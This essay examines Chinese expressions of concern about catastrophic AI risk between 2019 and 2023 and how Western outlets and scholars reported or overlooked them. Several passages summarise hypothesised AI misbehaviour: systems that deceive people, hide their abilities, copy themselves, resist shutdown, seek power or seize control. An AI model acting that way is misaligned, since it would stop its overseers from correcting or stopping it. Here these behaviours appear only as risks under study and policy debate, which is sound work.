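In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, along with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. It sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had earlier done AI research at a leading Chinese university. The declaration describes risks from frontier AI systems and the need for countries to cooperate on them. Because the Chinese government had signed an English text, the usual difficulty of translating *anquan* and *kekong* did not arise.

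The meaning was clear, but China's motive for signing was not, and Sheehan offers two explanations. The Chinese leadership may have shared the concern, which would fit Xi's statement a few weeks earlier, or it may mainly have wanted to avoid being excluded from international rule-making. He calls the signature a significant marker but not definitive evidence.

The circumstances support both explanations. Beijing sent a vice minister from the ministry whose advisers had written about human control, rather than someone from the internet regulator, which polices content. But Wu sounded optimistic in remarks that Arcesati summarises, expecting AI, and AGI in particular, to merge with biological, physical and digital systems and bring about "a new industrial revolution". Arcesati also notes that Chinese diplomats increasingly wanted the United Nations to have more power over AI governance. If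 China hoped to influence the rules, it had a reason to attend a rival forum as well.

The motives are compatible, since a government can worry about a danger and also want a say in how others deal with it. The signature is at least some evidence against the idea that Beijing regarded all talk of catastrophic risk as a Western trick to hold China back. A government that believed this would have had good reason to stay away, or to attend and refuse to sign.

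### What would fix the meaning

Drafting records would be the most direct evidence of what "controllable" meant. Earlier versions of the 2021 Ethical Norms might show who proposed the clause on human control and whether anyone tried to remove it. The clause very probably referred to advanced AI if it came from Zeng Yi or Huang Tiejun, both members of the committee in 2019, but it would have a narrower meaning if it came from a lawyer worried about automated court decisions. Drafting records for the Global AI Governance Initiative could also show whether Xi's staff took the phrase from the committee or arrived at it through talks with foreign governments.

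Official commentaries are easier to obtain. The Party often explains an important document in its newspapers after releasing it. Sheehan used such explanations to interpret a clause on AI *anquan* in a Party decision of July 2024, along with the clause's position in the document. The clause appeared among threats such as unsafe food and biological hazards, and a separate section dealt with AI-generated content, so he could rule out censorship as its subject with some confidence. The commentaries were less consistent, with one official explainer mentioning employment and privacy and an article in the *People's Daily* discussing the safety and controllability of large models. Researchers could apply the same method to Xi's 2018 remarks by collecting what the Party press wrote about them in the following weeks.

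Required tests would be the most convincing evidence of what "controllable" meant, because companies have to spend money on them. A regulator who feared loss of control would make developers check whether a system hides its abilities, copies itself or resists being switched off. One worried about foreign suppliers would ask where the chips come from, and one concerned with censorship would test how the system answers political questions. Sheehan says the *anquan* assessments in China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes served to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and material that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

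## Chinese signatures and speeches in 2023

In 2023 several Chinese scientists signed English texts about AI risk whose interpretation did not depend on the meaning of *kekong*. Some explicitly mention human extinction. Foreign readers no longer had to guess what worried the signatories, but they could still doubt that anyone else in China agreed.

### A letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to step in if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and other AI research could continue. The institute dates the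 letter 22 March, while Zeng Yi's research centres give 29 March.

Zeng and Huang Tiejun both signed the open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Neither had to stop any work, because no Chinese laboratory was known to have a model as powerful as GPT-4. A pause would have held back the leading American companies while Chinese developers caught up, so a sceptic could attribute the Chinese signatures to national interest.

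Zeng gave his own reasons in Chinese in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, printed on 12 May (Shen, 2023). He complained that AI companies were all moving into large models while few people talked about preventing the risks. He said generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought six months was too short to think through the risks and guard against them, but much better than no preparation. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change, and possibly more urgent. National interest does not explain these answers very well, since his complaint applied to Chinese companies as much as to American ones.

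Other signatories had more ordinary worries. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one named Zhang, who expected large models to put many people out of work and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted time to work out how students should use ChatGPT. Only a signatory named Cai, probably the computer scientist Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, talked about machines surpassing people. He thought humanity had "a couple of years" left and could not simply pray that a smarter AI would have compassion. Counting the Chinese names on the letter would therefore overstate how many signatories feared losing control of AI.

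Zeng also tried to find out how many people in China agreed with him. His Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance ran an anonymous online survey, *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), which collected 566 answers by 4 April.

| Opinion on the pause | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39 |
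| Pause all research on large models | 5.65 |
| Do not pause | 30.57 |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.51 |

About a third of the respondents wanted some kind of pause, while 90.81 per cent wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society. Most respondents (86.04 per cent) also expected the technology to have a somewhat or very positive effect on society.

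People who worked on large models were more opposed to a pause. The percentages for this group are consistent with a total of 70 people, of whom 32 opposed the pause and 57 wanted the mandatory framework. Some supporters of a pause cited lack of control, threats to human existence and the enslavement of humanity, while others feared unemployment or misuse.

The sample has the same weakness as the 2021 survey by Zeng and Sun Kang, since respondents selected themselves. But Zeng had signed the letter and had no obvious reason to publish figures showing that two thirds of his respondents did not share his view. The result suggests that a sizeable minority agreed with him on the pause and many more agreed on the need for binding rules. However, "governance" is a broad word, and support for it does not imply a fear of superintelligence.

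### The statement on extinction risk

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, dated 30 May, is a single sentence in which the signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or a budget. They made a stronger claim about the danger than the signatories of the March letter did, but demanded less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could sign the statement even though the pause proposed in March would have stopped his company's most advanced work.

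TechNode counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor there. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They evidently valued the Chinese names, because they listed "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signatories, alongside the heads of the leading American and British laboratories.

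The count depends on who qualifies as a Chinese expert. A copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May also includes Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, and two philosophers at universities in Hong Kong. Counting all three raises the share to about 1.6 per cent.

By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety had added more signatories with Chinese affiliations, including Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Cai Hengjin, who held a post in the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Those from industry included a research director at SenseTime, a research scientist at ByteDance, and Alvin Wang Graylin, who ran the China business of the electronics company HTC. The list does not give the ByteDance scientist's location. These additions widen the group somewhat, but a research director's signature does not commit a company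 as its chief executive's would.

### Zeng in the Global Times and at the United Nations

On 4 June Zeng defended both documents in the Global Times, an English-language newspaper owned by the Party's People's Daily. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reproduces the article. Zeng admitted that perhaps only a minority had signed, but expected the majority to follow them. He presented safety as a condition for the "steady and healthy development" of AI, wording that Chinese officials were unlikely to object to.

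He then described two ways in which AI could threaten human existence. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as people regard ants, and compete with them for resources. He thought the second danger was more pressing and did not require AGI. Present systems process information without understanding what a human being is, or what life and death are. Such a system might unknowingly do something that endangers humanity, and people might not notice in time. AI could also inflame hatred between groups, or kill people as an autonomous weapon.

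In this article, Zeng took extinction seriously, but he worried first about machines that are too stupid to know what they are doing. Readers who equate existential risk with superintelligence could easily miss this. Zhang Bo had said something similar at Wuzhen the year before about losing control of rudimentary machines, though he had lesser harms in mind.

Zeng wanted developers to release safety solutions, researchers to put AI through "extreme and stress testing", and all countries to join a global AI safety committee. These were one professor's proposals, though he listed his official posts when signing the article, including membership of the MOST expert committee.

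A week later BAAI devoted a day of its annual conference in Beijing to AI safety. Organising a session is a small commitment, but China's two main AI conferences had not held one on the subject. BAAI had published a sentence on superintelligence in 2019, and it was now presenting the topic to an audience of Chinese researchers.

In July, Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes his warning that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and thought that finding such reasons might take decades. His account of superintelligence was more alarming than anything in the 2019 principles he had drafted.

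Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke for his government at the same meeting. He said the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", prevent risks "beyond human control", and make sure people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He did not mention extinction, but his call for a stop button had nothing to do with chip supplies and little to do with censorship. Three months later, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a clause on human control.

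The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence and wants governments to cooperate on the problem. It chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese diplomacy. But they show that by July an official could talk to the Security Council about stopping AI in terms close to those of China's worried scientists.

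### Ditchley Park and the October paper

The year's most demanding statement came from an October meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the meeting with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. Nineteen people signed it, four of them from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman of BAAI.

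They believed future systems might "escape human control altogether" and that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. Unlike the signatories of the CAIS statement, they proposed specific measures.

- **Registration.** Anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability would have to register it, including copies and offshoots of open-source models.
- **Audits.** Independent auditors would examine the leading developers' security and the safety of their models. Governments would also monitor large data centres.
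- **Shutdown.** Governments would define "red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.
- **Money.** Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and governments would fund academic and non-profit work in the same proportion.

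Press reports at the start of November put the spending demand at 30 per cent and described a proposal for an international regulatory body. These reports were almost certainly about the same statement, but the figure in its text is "one third", and it calls only for an "international coordination process".

The Chinese version is no milder than the English. It states that AI "will" (*jiang*, 将) pose an existential risk, where the English has "may", though the difference is small because a risk is uncertain by definition. The Chinese text also avoids the ambiguity of *kekong* by describing AI that may completely leave "human control" (*renlei de kongzhi*), which is hard to confuse with control of a supply chain.

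The convenors sounded less united in their remarks to the press. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they train or release a system, and Russell said that developers who cannot do so must not build it. The two Chinese convenors, Zhang and Yao, called for heavy investment in safety research and for global cooperation, respectively. They had signed the same demands as their colleagues, but to the press they emphasized the ones least likely to annoy a government or a company.

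In the same month, 24 authors published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper on extreme risks from AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* identifies four of them as Chinese: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The paper describes how an autonomous system might adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until humans could no longer regain control, possibly leading to human extinction. It recommends registration, tests for dangerous capabilities, and spending a third of research budgets on safety and ethics. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the Ditchley statement, which contains many of the same proposals, so the two texts are not really independent evidence of Chinese opinion.

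The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the day after scientists published the Ditchley statement. Signing did not commit the government to any of the thresholds or spending targets in the scientists' statement.

### The people who signed

Eight people account for most of the year's Chinese signatures.

| Person | Post in 2023 | Texts signed or co-written | MOST expert committee |
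|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | March letter, CAIS statement, Ditchley statement | Member |
| Huang Tiejun | Professor, Peking University; head of BAAI | March letter | Member |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua | CAIS statement, Ditchley statement, October paper | No record |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | CAIS statement | No record |
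| Andrew Yao | Dean of a computer science institute at Tsinghua | Ditchley statement, October paper | No record |
| Zhang HongJiang | Chairman of BAAI | Ditchley statement | No record |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | October paper | Chair |
| Gao Qiqi | Dean at a law and politics university in Shanghai | October paper | Member |

Yao, the most eminent scientist in the group, won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, and taught at American universities for decades before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Zhang Ya-Qin was an executive at Microsoft for many years and later president of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies. According to a news report from his own institute, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), he is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for scientists who are not Chinese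 citizens.

Zhang HongJiang belongs to America's National Academy of Engineering, also as a foreign member, according to profiles published by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meeting series that began at Ditchley.

Zeng has held more advisory posts than the others. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization and a United Nations advisory body on AI. Xue studies public policy rather than computer science. Huang's institute trained large models, so he had more at stake in the March letter than someone who didn't build them.

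The eight were a narrow but well-connected group. Four worked at Tsinghua, two ran BAAI, and four also sat on the ministry's committee.

### Did they speak for anyone else?

A critic can accept that all eight signatories were sincere and still see their signatures as little evidence about China.

1. Only a handful of people in China signed.
2. The best known of them had made their careers partly abroad.
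3. They signed texts that Western organisations had initiated, mostly for a Western public.
4. Such people tend to share the opinions of their foreign colleagues, whatever others in China think.
5. Their signatures therefore reveal little about Chinese scientific opinion, and less about Chinese policy.

Only a handful of the signatories were Chinese, but their 0.8 per cent share does not measure Chinese opinion. For that, the critic needs the proportion of Chinese scientists who would have signed. Three signatures would be a high rate of support if the organisers had written to ten people in China, and a very low one if they had written to three hundred, so the rate cannot be judged without the number of invitations. An organisation in San Francisco would also have found it easier to reach people at Stanford than in Wuhan.

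The claim about international careers fits Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang HongJiang well. It fits Zeng and Huang less well, since both held their main posts in Beijing and had published on superintelligence in Chinese or for Chinese institutions years earlier. People who have worked abroad can also still have influence in China. Chinese officials look to academics for ideas from abroad, so Yao's foreign contacts may make him more useful to the government, even though they make him less typical.

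Western organisations initiated the March letter and the CAIS statement, but two of the four convenors at Ditchley were deans at Tsinghua, and the group also issued its statement in Chinese. Several signatories also spoke to audiences at home. Zeng explained the pause to readers of a Shanghai newspaper, and Huang had debated strong AI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation in 2018. In September 2024 Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓*, a Chinese report on a later dialogue in Venice. It repeats the scientists' warning that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity. The institute would have had no need to post this in Chinese on a university website if the aim had been only to please foreign hosts.

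The critic has a stronger case about shared opinions. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, relayed Russell's case for the March letter on its website in *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell sits on the institute's academic committee, and he then helped to convene the Ditchley meeting. People who meet this often will influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same opinion from people who had never met.

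But some Chinese researchers outside this circle were writing similar things. They had certainly read Western work too, but they were writing their own papers, not just signing a statement someone else had written. In September 2023 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published a survey of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI, the group warned that agents more intelligent than people might develop ambitions and "attempt to seize control of the world". The warning was one passage in a long technical review for other engineers. A team at Tianjin University published a survey of methods for aligning language models and another that covered tests for power-seeking. Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo, co-wrote another survey on alignment that October, although three of his co-authors worked at Concordia AI.

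The critic's conclusion about policy is half right. Xue, Zeng, Huang and Gao Qiqi advised the science ministry, and they probably raised the danger there as well as in public. But officials can ignore advisers, and none of the four signed on behalf of the committee. Their signatures are good evidence that officials could hear the warning from their own appointees, but very poor evidence that the officials agreed. The ambassador's July speech is better evidence on that point because he spoke for the state.

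The signatories also seem to have faced no consequences. Zeng signed in March and again in May, wrote for a Party-owned newspaper in June, and addressed the Security Council in July. The authorities apparently found his views acceptable, or at least harmless. Tolerating his views is not the same as endorsing them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings about extinction were taboo in Beijing.

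### Evidence of wider support

CAIS could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many people in China it invited to sign its statement and how many refused. A refusal would not necessarily mean disagreement, because a scientist might agree with the statement but not want to sign a foreign petition.

Institutional signatures would carry more weight than individual ones. Tsinghua's deans signed as individuals, and the university itself did not sign. If the MOST expert committee had adopted the Ditchley statement, or even just its sentence on existential risk, Xue and Zeng would clearly have spoken for more than themselves.

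Support from people with something to lose would be especially strong evidence of concern. A third of a research budget is a lot of money for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a Chinese chief executive who endorsed that figure would be accepting a real cost. The closest example was in March 2024, when the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the statement of the second dialogue, held in Beijing, and so endorsed red lines for AI development.

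Officials could have shown agreement by adopting the scientists' more unusual demands. Phrases such as "human control" are too common to trace to anyone. Registration is a better test of agreement, because China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, and Concordia AI points out that neither procedure targeted the dangers of the most advanced models. A regulator who shared the signatories' fears could have added a question to the existing forms about whether a model could deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

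## What Western observers noticed and what they left out

Most of the signatures and speeches of 2023 were publicly available in English, as the Beijing AI Principles had been since 2019. Foreign readers could still overlook or discount them. A text was *unknown* to a group if its members wrote as though it did not exist, *partly reported* if writers described it without its passage on catastrophic risk, and *doubted* if they passed on the warning but gave reasons to distrust it.

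To discount a Chinese warning, Western observers had to consider it and doubt it, which they could not do with a warning they left out. It is hard to prove that they didn't know about a warning, because people read more than they write about. The text they are most likely to have missed at first is the 2021 paper on AGI by Liu Yuqing, Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and others, which Sheehan, and Wasil and Durgin, were discussing in English in 2024. Partial reporting is easier to establish, because anyone can compare a report with the original.

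### One magazine article and its copies

MIT Technology Review covered the Beijing AI Principles within days of their launch. The law firm CMS titled its digest of the article *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a question most foreign readers seem to have had. The magazine thought the code might show that Beijing was willing to rethink how it used AI. The version reposted by the financial research firm Finadium quotes the principle on privacy, dignity and freedom, lists the institutions involved, and turns to the trade war and American controls on Huawei. It ends with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Beijing, who found the Chinese principles so similar to Western ones that he was "quite optimistic". This version does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

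The article spread more widely than most. The website EISMD reposted part of it. *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, from the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, summarised it and added that such general wording could mean quite different things to different readers. CMS's lawyers also concentrated on privacy and surveillance. A reader who saw the story in four places might have thought that four journalists had read the principles and found nothing about superintelligence, when all four versions went back to one article.

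TechNode, an English-language outlet that covers Chinese technology, did mention the clause. Its commentator thought the Beijing principles had more substance than the OECD's, partly because the text "even acknowledges the risks of Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence", but found it "hard to take them seriously" because of China's surveillance systems and its research on recognising people's ethnicity.

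The commentator clearly doubted the state's treatment of its citizens, but not the drafters, who had "a good track record" and probably meant what they wrote. Nothing in the commentary suggests that their concern about superintelligence was insincere, and the commentator did not mention the subject again.

### Human control as a story about Big Tech

In September 2021 the MOST expert committee published its Ethical Norms, which included a clause that AI should always remain under human control. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post connected the norms with "Beijing's goal of reining in Big Tech" in the headline of *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, and emphasised user rights and control over data. The British trade site Verdict also stressed privacy and user autonomy.

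Both outlets mentioned human control. Verdict reported that humans should have full decision-making power. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Gets Ethical Guidelines For the First Time* carried an extract from the Hong Kong story, according to which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and the aim was to keep AI "always under the control of humans". The extract mentions this alongside the right to refuse an AI service or leave a conversation with one, which makes human control sound like consumer protection.

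That was a reasonable way to read the Norms in 2021, when Beijing was restraining its large technology companies and the committee had not mentioned superintelligence. Their reporting was not really partial, since the reporters passed on the relevant words. But they did not mention the other possible meaning, even though the same committee had called two years earlier for research on the risks of more advanced AI.

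### Three signatures in the news

The 30 May 2023 statement on extinction risk is a better test. Its meaning was plain, and the Center for AI Safety told reporters in its press release that professors from Chinese universities had signed it, though it did not name them.

Neither the New York Times' *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) nor the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) named a Chinese signatory. Roose named the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and mentioned that Yann LeCun of Meta had not signed.

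A Reuters report came a little closer to identifying the Chinese signatories. The copy printed by Malay Mail (2023) mentions professors from institutions "ranging from Harvard to China's Tsinghua University", but doesn't say who signed from Tsinghua or how many. Tech Newsday's *AI experts advocate mitigating extinction risk* listed Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua among the prominent signatories. The next day, TechNode named all three Chinese experts in *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) and mentioned them in the headline.

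The trade publication AI Business gave China the most emphasis but misdescribed its involvement. Under the headline *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight*, Deborah Yao (2023) introduced the statement with "This time, China joins them". The Chinese government had not joined anything, and Chinese scientists had already signed the March letter. The article names none of the Chinese signatories and instead discusses remarks by Xi Jinping at a national security meeting, which Yao took to concern China's own security rather than global safety. She was probably right about the remarks, but they are not evidence of what Zeng Yi thought about extinction.

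The omission mattered particularly for the suspicion, reported in the Los Angeles Times, that AI executives were talking about doom to advertise their products or to help write the rules. Those motives don't explain well why Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan signed, since both were academics with no chatbot to promote. But they don't fit Hinton either, since he had left Google to speak freely. The newspaper did quote him, so its readers had one counterexample even without the Chinese names.

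Inferring much from the missing names alone would be unfair. A reporter picking five of the 370 signatories at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the three Chinese experts. In practice, reporters pick famous people, and few American readers had heard of Zeng. Roose and the Los Angeles Times made no claim about China's attitude to AI, so neither misdescribed Chinese opinion. The omission would be more serious in an article arguing that China did not care about the danger.

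### A comparison that found no existential risk

The German journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* had reprinted the Beijing text without comment on a single page, where AI-ethics scholars could find the superintelligence clause at the end. The most notable omission is in Hagendorff (2019), *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which compared 21 sets of guidelines and recorded which topics each one covered. Hagendorff included the Beijing AI Principles, which he labelled the AI principles of China, because he wanted texts from the three largest AI "superpowers". He recorded them as covering privacy, accountability, fairness, human oversight and the future of employment, among other topics. He then wrote that none of the guidelines discussed the danger of "a malevolent AGI or existential threats", and called this the most striking gap.

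Under his own rule for counting topics, Hagendorff should have counted the Beijing text's sentence calling for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. He ignored isolated mentions in long documents but counted them in short texts made up entirely of such mentions. The Beijing text has 766 words by his count, and most of its principles are one or two sentences long. He also left his table's row for military uses and an AI arms race blank for Beijing, although the text calls for avoiding a "malicious AI race".

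Hagendorff's sentence, read strictly, could be true of the Beijing AI Principles, which mention "potential risks" but not malevolence or extinction. It is not true of the Asilomar AI Principles, which were also among his 21 and which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". He missed a Californian warning that was plainer than the Chinese one. His mistake is evidence that some ethics scholars paid little attention to existential risk, wherever the text came from, but only weak evidence of a blind spot about China.

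He suggested that the subject was missing because computer scientists had written most of the guidelines and tend to regard strong AI as absurd. But Zeng, the lead drafter in Beijing, was a researcher at an institute of automation, and he had included superintelligence.

Hagendorff's comparison alone cannot show how the whole field read these documents. Fjeld and colleagues, and Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, also compared AI guidelines in 2019. Checking whether they included the Beijing text, and if so whether they recorded the clause, would help show how typical Hagendorff's reading was.

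Danit Gal's essay in Nesta's collection *The AI Powered State* (2020) is a milder case of partial reporting. Gal saw that the last Beijing principle was unusual, but described it as planning for "the expected development trajectory of AI". Her readers would have learned that Chinese drafters were thinking ahead, but not that they had superintelligence in mind. The collection had chapters on health care, schools, smart cities and social credit, so practical uses of AI were the natural subject.

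Analysts at MERICS in Berlin drew on her description in their policy advice in 2021, citing the Nesta essay when they called the Beijing principles "applicable and action-oriented". They also cited the principles, so they had access to the clause, but they discussed the text's origins, its idea of harmony and its diplomatic language without mentioning superintelligence.

MERICS (2021) treated other Chinese documents in the same way. Its timeline includes the 2018 and 2019 standards papers, which discuss machines making decisions nobody foresaw and algorithms that improve themselves. From the 2018 paper, MERICS took three ethical considerations: human interest, liability, and the consistency of rights and responsibilities. It describes the 2017 book by Tencent and CAICT as containing one of China's earliest in-depth discussions of AI safety, but only in an endnote, which cites Ding.

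The MERICS analysts left out the warnings about advanced AI rather than weighing and rejecting them, so their report does not show that informed readers found the warnings unconvincing.

### The translators

China specialists gave English readers much fuller access. Jeffrey Ding translated Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence in 2018 as part of a large body of work. His newsletter had reached 48 issues by the time The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* summarised the lessons he had drawn from that work.

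DigiChina, then based at New America, translated the MOST committee's Governance Principles in full, including the sentence on the risks of more advanced AI. Its translators wrote "safe/secure" for *anquan* and left readers to decide which was meant. Their introduction quotes the Beijing AI Principles' heading on "long-term planning" but not the clause beneath it.

The same project translated a draft pledge by China's AI industry alliance. According to New America, the translators took its phrase "secure/safe and controllable" as a sign that the pledge fitted wider trends in Chinese digital governance. They had seen the phrase in many other contexts and did not mistake it for a warning about AI escaping human control.

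CSET's October 2021 translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), opens with a summary that lists human control over AI among the subjects covered. The summary adds that the document does not specify how the norms would be enforced and mentions no punishments. Readers therefore had both the relevant passage and a good reason for caution, which is consistent with the view that Western observers saw such statements but discounted them.

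None of these translators set out to collect Chinese warnings about catastrophic risk. Concordia AI did in its October 2023 survey, but it is a Beijing organisation, so the survey does not show Western observers noticing the subject for themselves.

### The readers with most at stake

The AI-safety community learned of the Beijing principles early, but through a report that left out superintelligence, the community's main worry. In 2019 the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI-safety research, linked to Xinhua's English report on the launch. A reader commented that "Beijing" in the headline did not mean the national government, and listed the institutions that had taken part. This was a useful correction, because the headline made the principles look more official than they were. But someone who read only the report and the comment would not have learned that the principles addressed superintelligence.

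Three years later, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) criticised her colleagues' "persistent assumption that one's ability to act is restricted to the United States". Grace, who surveys AI researchers, had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and she found corresponding with them much like dealing with Americans. Her evidence was this correspondence, although Zhao's essay and the Beijing principles would also have supported her point.

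Her essay also shows why Chinese opinion mattered to this group. Many of its members believed that if America slowed down, a less careful rival would build dangerous AI anyway. Grace tested this belief with a simple game between two players. Building AI costs one unit and carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. These are the average results for the player choosing a row:

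| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If *q* is the chance that the other side builds, holding back yields −10*q* on average and building yields −1 − 5*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is below 20 per cent. Grace stresses that her numbers are invented. But anyone reasoning this way needed to estimate what China would do, and evidence that influential Chinese scientists feared a disaster had some bearing on that estimate.

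Other members of the community made their estimates without referring to that evidence. In the spring of 2023, a participant in an online exchange claimed that neither China's leaders nor the researchers who advised them were really concerned about AI safety, and suspected that the researchers raised it only to get along with Western academics. The participant may have been right about the leaders, but the claim was too sweeping about the advisers, as earlier writings by Huang Tiejun and Zeng show. The claim resembles the discounted view, but the participant gave no reason to doubt any particular text.

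The organisers of the extinction statement noticed its Chinese signatories. In June 2023, the week after the statement was published, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter put China first in a list of countries represented and linked to an explanation by a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences of why he had signed.

### Where "overlooked" fits

The AI-safety community best fits the description "overlooked" from 2019 to 2022. Its members cared about loss of control, and some had a link to news of the Beijing principles, but the arguments described here left out the Chinese warnings. The description is less accurate for 2023, when some members publicised the Chinese signatures and others dismissed the idea of Chinese concern.

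The general news media and AI-ethics scholars noticed the documents but left out the passages on advanced AI. MIT Technology Review, Gal and Hagendorff all knew of the Beijing principles, but none of them mentioned the clause on superintelligence. Hagendorff's treatment of Asilomar is a reason not to blame every such omission on ignorance of China.

Among China specialists, Ding, DigiChina and CSET translated the relevant passages into English, and CSET also gave reasons for caution. MERICS was the exception, because its analysts knew the documents but left the passages out.

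These are selected cases, and other articles could lead to a different conclusion. TechNode's coverage alone shows that a reporter could find the clause in 2019 and the three names in 2023.

### A count of the coverage

For a proper count, researchers would choose a list of English-language newspapers, magazines and technology sites before looking at their coverage. They would then collect every article from 2019 to 2023 that made a claim about whether people in China worried about advanced AI. An article would not qualify merely because it failed to name Zeng, since it would be unfair to expect every reporter to list him. A tally of what journalists wrote would count an article and its reprints once, though a separate tally could include the reprints to estimate what readers saw.

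Two people would then independently record whether each article mentioned a Chinese text or signatory, included the passage on catastrophic risk, and gave a reason for doubt. A random sample of about 400 articles would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. If there were fewer than 400 articles, the researchers could read them all.

The view that Western observers overlooked Chinese warnings would gain support if most articles that called China indifferent mentioned none, while the view that they discounted the warnings would gain support if most of those articles described them and explained why they carried little weight. The count might also show that very few articles called China indifferent, which would mean that the assumption of Chinese silence was less common in the press than its critics believed.

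## Explanations for the lack of notice

Observers have offered or implied at least eight reasons why English-language writers left out Chinese warnings about advanced AI. Most sound plausible on their own, so each needs checking against the warnings that people missed.

Four cases help separate the explanations because each combines language and subject differently. The Beijing AI Principles were available in English and looked like a document on ethics. The 2021 AGI paper was technical and in Chinese. The 2021 Ethical Norms were also in Chinese, but had "ethical" in their title. The three Chinese signatures of May 2023 were on an English sentence about extinction.

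English-language writers also missed different things in each document. They overlooked the superintelligence clause in the Beijing principles, the entire AGI paper for about three years, the possible reference to advanced AI in the Norms, and the Chinese names under the CAIS statement.

An explanation can match this pattern and still be wrong, so it remains an inference unless someone involved has testified to it or a study has tested it.

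### Language

A language barrier could explain why Western readers missed the AGI paper, but it does not explain the other three cases. The Beijing principles and the CAIS statement were in English, and an English translation of the Norms came out within about a month.

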